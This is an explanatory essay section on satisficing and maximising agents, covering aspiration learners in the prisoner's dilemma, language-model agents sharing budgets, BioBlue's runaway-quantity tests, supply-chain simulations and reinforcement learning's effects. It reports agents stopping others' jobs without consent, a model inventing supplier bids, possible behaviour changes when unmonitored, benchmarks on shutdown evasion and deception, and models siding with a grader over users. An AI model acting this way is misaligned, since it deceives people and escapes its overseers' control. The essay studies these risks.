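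*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses feedback loops like this as one of several destabilising dynamics. Its main example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary market imbalances. The booksellers took days to reach an absurd price, which gave a person time to notice, whereas trading programs act much faster than the people supervising them.

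Hammond and colleagues also point out that agents can destabilise a market by all acting the same way at once, because they respond to the same signal with similar strategies. They expect this to get worse if a few AI models make the decisions for very many agents. Most of the evidence they review on destabilising dynamics comes from small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms.

### Satisficers in the prisoner's dilemma

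The best-studied of these games is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two agents that each maximise the payoff of the current round both defect and get 1.

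An aspiration learner repeats its last action if that action gave a payoff of at least its aspiration level, and otherwise switches. It does not need to know the payoffs in advance, or even that another player exists. If both players use this rule with the same aspiration level, the outcome depends on that level.

| Aspiration level | After both cooperate | After only one defects | After both defect | Long-run average payoff |
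|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | both cooperate | both defect | both defect | 3 or 1, depending on the start |
| 2 | both cooperate | both defect | both cooperate | 3 |
| 4 | both defect | both defect | both cooperate | 2 |

With an aspiration level of 2, the players reach lasting cooperation within two rounds from any start, because mutual cooperation satisfies both of them and mutual defection satisfies neither. With a level of 0.5, the payoff of 1 from mutual defection is good enough, so three of the four possible starts lead to permanent mutual defection. With a level of 4, even mutual cooperation leaves both players unsatisfied, and they alternate between cooperating and defecting forever.

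So modest satisficers can do three times as well as agents that maximise each round's payoff, but only if both players are satisficers. Against a player that always defects, a satisficer with an aspiration of 2 alternates between cooperating for 0 and defecting for 1, averaging 0.5. The defector averages 3, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to change.

The quick recovery from mutual defection also depends on both players switching in the same round. If each dissatisfied player switches only with probability $s$, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation takes $(3-2s)/s^2$ rounds on average. That is 1 round if they always switch, 8 if they switch half the time, and 280 if they switch one time in ten.

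Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, found an even larger effect in learners that adjust their probability of cooperating instead of switching outright. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an aspiration level of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, both players were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With a learning rate of 1/16, they were still cooperating only about 37 per cent of the time after two million rounds. In theory, they will eventually cooperate for good, but a real system is unlikely to run long enough for that guarantee to matter.

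Low aspirations lead to worse outcomes when players make mistakes. Izquierdo and colleagues ran learners with an aspiration level of 0.5 that started out cooperating 90 per cent of the time. Without mistakes, about 70 per cent of runs ended in mutual cooperation, but when players occasionally chose the wrong action, mutual defection was the only outcome that lasted. The simple switching rule shows why, since one accidental defection by either player ends mutual cooperation, while mutual defection ends only if both cooperate by accident in the same round. If each player errs one time in a hundred, mutual cooperation lasts about 50 rounds and mutual defection about 10,000.

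### Aspirations that adapt

A designer who does not know the payoffs cannot be sure of choosing a level between 1 and 3, but the agents could learn what to expect. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied two players whose aspirations move towards the payoffs they receive, with occasional small random shocks. A player switches only after a disappointing payoff, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. They proved that if aspirations adapt slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run.

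A simplified version, in which a disappointed player always switches, shows how this can happen. Suppose both players are defecting and have come to expect a payoff of 1. Each player's aspiration moves a tenth of the way towards their latest payoff. A shock then raises the first player's aspiration to 1.2.

| Round | Actions (first, second) | Payoffs | Aspirations before the round |
|---:|---|---|---|
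| 1 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1.20, 1.00 |
| 2 | cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 1.18, 1.00 |
| 3 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1.06, 1.40 |
| 4 | cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 1.06, 1.36 |

The second player's windfall of 5 raises its aspiration, so a payoff of 1 no longer satisfies it. Both players then switch to cooperation and stay with it, and their aspirations climb slowly towards 3. A similar shock at that point, from 3 to 3.2, disrupts cooperation, but the players return to it permanently in round 16. Small upward shocks therefore leave the players cooperating in the long run, whether they start from mutual defection or mutual cooperation.

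Slow adaptation is essential here. If each aspiration equals the last payoff, the same first shock leads to an endless cycle in which the players take turns exploiting each other, with a round of mutual defection in between. Each player's payoff averages 1.75 per round.

Falling aspirations also partly protect a satisficer against a player that always defects. A satisficer that starts with an aspiration of 2 and adjusts it by a tenth each round cooperates with such a player six times. By then its aspiration is below 1, the payoff for mutual defection, so it settles for defecting. This limits its losses, but falling aspirations could also lead two satisficers that fall short of their aspirations to accept mutual defection.

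Other models give less encouraging results. In the model in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001), a stable outcome can be either efficient, meaning no alternative would make one player better off without hurting the other, or an equilibrium like mutual defection. Which one the players reach depends on their initial aspirations. Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1998) concluded in *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels* that in many kinds of social interaction, rules that adjust an aspiration using only the player's own payoff cannot guarantee an efficient outcome.

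Results in larger populations are also mixed. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* considers many agents that meet new partners each round and share one aspiration level, based on a statistic such as the average payoff. If they respond strongly enough to disappointment, a constant fraction of them cooperates. Lim and Wittek (2018) note in *Satisfied-Defect, Unsatisfied-Cooperate* that cooperation is still less common than defection under the usual aspiration-based rules. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, players sit on a grid and copy a neighbour only if dissatisfied. Intermediate aspirations can then produce almost complete cooperation, but very high ones lose nearly all of the benefit.

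### Aspirations that rise with success

In the simplified version of the 1998 model, an aspiration that follows payoffs stops rising when it reaches them, but an agent that raises its aspiration after every success has no such limit. Suppose two cooperating players start with an aspiration of 2 and raise it by 5 per cent after each satisfactory round. After nine rounds it exceeds 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and they fall into the same cycle as players with an aspiration of 4. Their average payoff drops from 3 to 2, even though the game has not changed.

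Aspirations can also rise because other agents succeed. In *Aspirations and Behavioral*, Ray summarises economic research with Garance Genicot in which people's aspirations come largely from their social surroundings. Higher aspirations can inspire effort, but still higher ones can lead to frustration and resentment. Artificial agents that set their aspirations by comparison can escalate as the booksellers did. If each of two depots aims to hold 5 per cent more than the other and they take turns to order, each full round raises both targets by about 10 per cent. Their stock then doubles about every seven rounds, even though each depot is a satisficer.

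Competition may also discourage designers from making aspirations flexible. Napel (2002) simulated satisficers in a small version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of a sum and the other accepts or rejects it. Players that were slow to adapt their aspirations got better bargains on average. A company might therefore prefer a stubborn agent, even though two stubborn agents may take longer to agree.

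### Learners that maximise reward

Ordinary reward-seeking learners do not simply defect from the start. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies two learners in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each learner estimates the long-term value of cooperating and of defecting, and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. It updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken.

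Goll and colleagues show that, under some conditions, the agents cooperated only temporarily, though for long enough that an observer would have thought the behaviour was stable. Raising the discount factor, so that the agents gave more weight to future rewards, could make them oscillate without ever settling on a policy. Part of the difficulty is that each agent is learning about another that keeps changing. Hammond and colleagues likewise note that this type of algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy under modest conditions when it learns alone, but can cycle without settling on one when it learns alongside others.

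Comparing these agents with the satisficers in the worked example is not a fair test of satisficing, even though both play the same game, because the two types of learner also differ in what they remember, how much they explore and whether they consider the future.

### AI agents that share a resource

Few studies directly compare satisficing and maximising in groups of agents. A good test would put satisficing and maximising versions of the same learner in a commons, a resource that several agents can draw on, and keep everything else the same. The main experiments on language-model agents with shared resources instead compare ways of organising a team.

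Theory suggests that satisficing would help only when the agents' targets fit within the supply. If three depot agents share 200 units a week and each has a target of 60, all three can be satisfied with 20 units left over, whereas maximisers would still compete. If each target is 70, at least one agent must go short, so satisficers also have a reason to outbid each other or take stock early.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents in the second situation. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with jobs to run on a shared computing budget. In one case, the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), but the budget allowed only 100 million. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible total.

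| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent acting for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per person, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per person, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Separate agents did much worse, mostly for reasons other than escalation. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs they never finished. Some agents did interfere with each other. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Oddly, runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an agent that never interferes may be better for the agents around it but lower the total score.

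Reorganising the agents helped even though their goals stayed the same. Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. With 4 or 8 users, these teams outperformed the single agent. In a related test in which agents competed to get software changes approved before a deadline, giving all the agents the same priority order and dropping the last change raised the result to 97 per cent of the best possible value. This suggests that the agents lacked a shared way to decide who should go without, which a cap on each agent's goal would not provide.

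Agents can also leave a resource unused because they all make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents with up to eight jobs to complete. In some groups all the agents saw the same number in their instructions, and in others each saw a different one. Using different numbers raised the average number of completed jobs from 5.12 to 7.25 for the model Sol and from 5.50 to 7.25 for Gemini. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition.

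Sol's agents chose option A 160 times out of 216 when they had shared numbers and 158 times when they had different ones. Yet nine of the 24 groups with different numbers completed all eight jobs, while none of the groups with shared numbers did. The improvement came from how the choices were spread across groups. Satisficers that follow identical rules may need a similar source of variation, because two players with an aspiration of 4 keep switching at the same time and so miss the chances for a good outcome that each gives the other.

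## Language models asked to keep quantities in bounds

Agents built on language models get most of their goals in words. A depot's owners could write "keep about 100 units in stock" and let the model decide how to do it. The limit would then hold only as long as the model followed the instruction.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep quantities in bounds over many steps. It set out to check a common assumption that language models are safer than reward-maximising agents because they predict text and do not persistently optimise anything.

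### Four small tasks

The tests used two small models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step, it received the current quantities, replied with one or two whole numbers, and then received its reward as text. Tasks with two goals gave a separate reward for each. The rewards were not used for training, so they could affect the model's behaviour only as information in its context. The context also included the model's earlier moves, although the current quantities were enough to choose well.

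| Task | What the model chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One set point | how much to consume while the level also changed at random | both models mostly stayed near the target |
| Two set points | how much of each of two resources to consume | both sometimes drove one level far past its target |
| Diminishing returns | how to split up to 10 units per step between two goals | both often fed one goal and dropped the other |
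| Renewable resource | how many potatoes to harvest from a stock that regrows | GPT-4o mini took too little, Haiku too much |

The instructions for the set-point tasks said that straying too far from a target would incur a penalty, and ended by telling the model to "optimise for the best rewards". They did not explicitly tell it to keep each level near its target, though doing so might have worked better.

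Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected examples and the raw logs, but no overall failure rates, because they wanted to catalogue the failures rather than rank the models. Their examples are good evidence that such failures occur, but not of how common they are.

### A level 10,978 above its target

GPT-4o mini produced the most extreme run, on the task with two set points. The table shows some steps from that run, with A and B as the two resources.

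| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A relative to target | B relative to target |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −2 | +24 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 32 | 0 | 20 | +10 | +327 |
| 33 | 0 | 25 | +7 | +354 |
| 45 | 0 | 80 | −2 | +955 |
| 46 | 5 | 0 | +5 | +948 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

The target for each resource was 100. From step 31, the model usually added five more units of B than the last time it had added any, so its consumption of B was both excessive and accelerating. Yet it kept A close to its target. Just before the final step, A was 6 units short and the model added exactly 6, so it could still use the numbers to correct a shortage. In the published steps from step 8 onwards, it added to A whenever A was below target and otherwise added to B, as though it had to add something at every step.

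In one of the less dramatic runs, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps and then let B climb to 227 above its target. In another, B was already 31 above its target when the model began adding 5 units at every step, and B finished 131 above.

The task made such mistakes hard to undo. The model could not remove anything, so it had to wait for random changes to bring an excess down. In the published steps, these changes ranged from −7 to +5, which averages −1 if all values in that range are equally likely. At that rate, an excess of 227 would take more than twice the length of the whole run to disappear. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models seldom recovered. The difficulty of reducing an excess helps to explain this, but not why the models kept adding more.

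Some of the examples barely count as failures. In one, Haiku used only the amounts 0 and 7, and B rose to 14 above its target, but roughly half of that excess was due to chance.

### Dropping one of two goals

On the diminishing-returns task, GPT-4o mini began one run with an even split of 5 and 5, moved to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and reached 0 and 10 by the sixth step. It was still choosing 0 and 10 at the end, when the totals were 125 and 1,105. The instructions for this run included a hint that balancing the totals was beneficial. The hint improved the models' performance but did not always prevent this failure.

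If the reward for each goal had followed the natural logarithm of its total, this run would have received about 70 per cent as much reward as one with balanced totals. Overshooting a set point can reduce the reward far more, because the penalty keeps growing.

The models in these tests lost reward by misbehaving, whereas the boat-racing agent gained points by circling in a lagoon. Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, notes that the rewards turned negative and the model did not respond to them. The rewards in BioBlue were sound but the models failed to follow them, so this is not a case of Goodhart's law. Better reward design, including the homeostatic rewards that Pihlakas recommends, cannot help a model that does not respond to its reward.

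### Possible explanations

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest four explanations but did not test them. The most convincing is that the models copied their own recent moves. Language models learn to continue text, and a list of earlier moves is text with a pattern in it. In the extreme run, the amounts of B rose in steps of five. On the renewable-resource task, GPT-4o mini began harvesting 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation at step 34 and was still doing so at step 100. By then the stock was returning to its maximum of 20 even after a harvest of 4, so the model could have taken 4 every time. In the run that ended with B 227 above its target, the amounts of B near the end counted down from 10 to 3, which continues a pattern but does not maximise anything.

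A controlled experiment supports part of this explanation. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They edited the record of the model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. Models made more mistakes at turn 100 when the record contained more mistakes, and larger models had the same problem. Removing the earlier turns reduced this effect.

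But copying cannot fully explain the failures, because a model with one set point also builds up a record of its own moves, and those runs mostly went well. The abstract of a revised version of *BioBlue* gives copying as the main hypothesis but does not explain why the failures occurred only with more than one goal.

Another explanation is that models fall back on maximising when they are uncertain. This fits the direction of the failures but not their size. The supply was unlimited and the instructions set no maximum amount, so a model trying to get as much of B as possible could have asked for a million units at once instead of adding five more than last time.

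The third explanation is that developers train models on a weighted sum of several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. This training might lead a model to sacrifice one goal for another, which could explain why models dropped a goal when returns diminished. It does not explain the overshooting, because the two set points were independent and driving B too high did not help A. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models on rewards that favour balance. The capped rewards that researchers have tried in language-model training limit a single score, so they do not test this idea.

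The last explanation is that long, repetitive interactions gradually push a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour. The failures often followed a period of good play, but the length of the run cannot be the only cause. The model that went from an even split to 0 and 10 did so in only six steps, when the text was far from filling its context, the amount a model can take in at once.

Hiding the record of earlier moves from the model would help distinguish between some of these explanations. If the overshooting stopped, the model was probably copying its earlier moves. Pihlakas proposed this test in 2025, along with regular reminders of the goal and an automatic "Runaway Index" to score how often and how early models fail. Pihlakas also noted that a model might continue a runaway even without the record, because it could infer the trend from a quantity's very high level. No results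 from these tests have appeared.

### Knowing when to do nothing

When a level is too high and the agent cannot reduce it, the agent should wait. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that models have trouble doing this with two goals, although the same models did it successfully with one.

Other tests have found a similar weakness in more capable models. *AgentAbstain* (2026) used pairs of tasks in which an agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. Across 17 models, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher when the right choice was to act. The share of tasks that all 17 models solved was 36 per cent for those that called for action and 9 per cent for those that called for restraint. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 per cent on the pairs.

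An agent with a spending limit also has to recognise in time when it cannot finish within its budget. *BAGEN* (2026) found that agents often recognised this late and stayed too optimistic. Stopping each run as soon as the model predicted failure saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens used in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models' predictions were therefore useful, but something outside the model had to act on them.

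Explicit permission to stop can also help. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes a strong "compulsion to act" in most agents and reports that telling them they could quit made them much safer with little loss of helpfulness. The depot's owners could likewise write "if stock is above 100, order nothing". The paper studied decisions about whether to continue a risky task, so its findings may not apply to a quantity that needs adjusting at every step.

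### Newer models in supply chains

Nobody has published a repeat of BioBlue on the models of 2026, or on reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected by earlier mistakes, even when every previous answer in the record was wrong. This gives some reason to expect better results from reasoning models. Pihlakas and Kuriakose worry that reasoning models might instead be more prone to drift, because they go over the same problem repeatedly.

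Supply-chain simulations are the closest available test. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) put four agents in charge of a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. Customers bought about 12 units per period, and an order usually took three periods to arrive. The agents had no set point for stock, but excess stock cost money to store, and a company with too little stock to fill at least 90 per cent of its customer's orders was disqualified.

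Amar tested three small reasoning models from 2026: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, compared with 6 or 7 times under a textbook ordering formula. Orders usually varied more further up the supply chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

These swings were bursts of ordering rather than runaway growth. In a typical game, a Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. These orders total 126, so with the 24 units it started with, the retailer had 150 to meet an expected demand of 144.

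Delays can make even a sensible agent overshoot. Suppose the depot agent wants 100 units, holds 60, and orders 40 that will take three days to arrive. If it ignores the incoming stock, it orders another 40 on each of the next two days, and the stock eventually reaches 180 if nobody buys anything. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which language-model agents, like people, failed to count incoming stock fully. One of these studies added budget caps to stop agents from over-ordering in a panic. The models may still be steadier than people. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found the same kind of amplification in teams of language-model agents, but their orders varied much less than those of human players in earlier experiments.

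Amar's agents mostly stayed within hard limits on truck size, production capacity and spending. The software blocked only 9 of 864 decisions for breaking these limits, and 8 of those were orders the company could not afford. The agents had been told that the software enforced the limits and recorded violations, so they might behave differently when unmonitored. When a limit is important, having software block a bad order is safer than relying on the model to follow an instruction. A similar check would have prevented the extreme BioBlue run by blocking any addition to a level already above its target.

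The results also varied widely when Amar repeated a game with the same model and customer demand. In one case, the variance of the factory's orders was 6.9 times that of customer demand in the first run and 113.4 times in the second. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) likewise describes agents whose decisions vary between runs with the same demand. Ten runs per model, as in BioBlue, may therefore be too few to estimate how often a rare failure occurs.

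### Business simulations without an upper limit

Most long-running business simulations tell the agent to make as much money as possible rather than to stay within limits. *AutoVend* (2026), for example, gives an agent 20 vending machines for 180 days and tells it to maximise its net assets. In a similar simulation from the AI testing company Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 and made up supplier bids along the way, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That shows what a capable model may do when told to maximise profit, but not whether it would stop at a stated amount.

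Instructions to maximise do not always lead to excess. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 often left its vending machine mostly empty and kept prices high even after sales had stopped. It also did worse at the highest reasoning setting than at the second-highest. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the model's context, so it condensed its memory more often and forgot more. If so, more reasoning could also make a model more likely to forget a limit during a long run.

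Instructions for real agents can combine an open-ended goal with a limit. Willison (2025), in *Project Vend*, quotes the instructions Claude 3.7 Sonnet received for managing a small office shop. The model was to make a profit without placing orders far larger than the shop could hold, about 30 of each product. A simulation could test limits more directly by asking an agent to finish the year with between $5,000 and $6,000 and checking whether it stopped trying to earn more.

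### Whether reinforcement learning weakens limits

If models do fall back on maximising, reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, because it trains them to raise a score. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues examined the related question of whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks covering six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, self-replicating and deceiving people.

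*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) uses this benchmark to track the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think through its training. The reinforcement-learning stage rewarded answers that an automatic checker could verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the behaviour in question.

| Training stage | Responses showing instrumental behaviour |
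|---|---:|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning, then fell below its starting level. Compared with the first stage, the final model stopped showing the behaviour on 13 tasks and started showing it on 3. The rate for a larger model in the same family also ended lower, going from 35.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent, but the researchers did not test its intermediate stages.

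This is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking. The size of the early peak is uncertain, because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of responses at that point, compared with 88 per cent for the final model. The benchmark also measures only what a model writes about a scenario, so it doesn't test whether the model pursues a quantity without limit. Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems gives a model little reason to gather resources. Training on open-ended business tasks might have a different effect.

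In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained each version further on invented documents to make it believe that the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. The models often sided with the grader, and did so more often as reinforcement learning went on.

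A stronger tendency to seek reward might improve results on BioBlue, where staying within limits earned the most reward. But if a faulty grader rewarded overshooting, it would lead the model to overshoot on purpose. More reinforcement learning could therefore help models keep to the limits that the grader rewards while making them more likely to break limits that it doesn't score.
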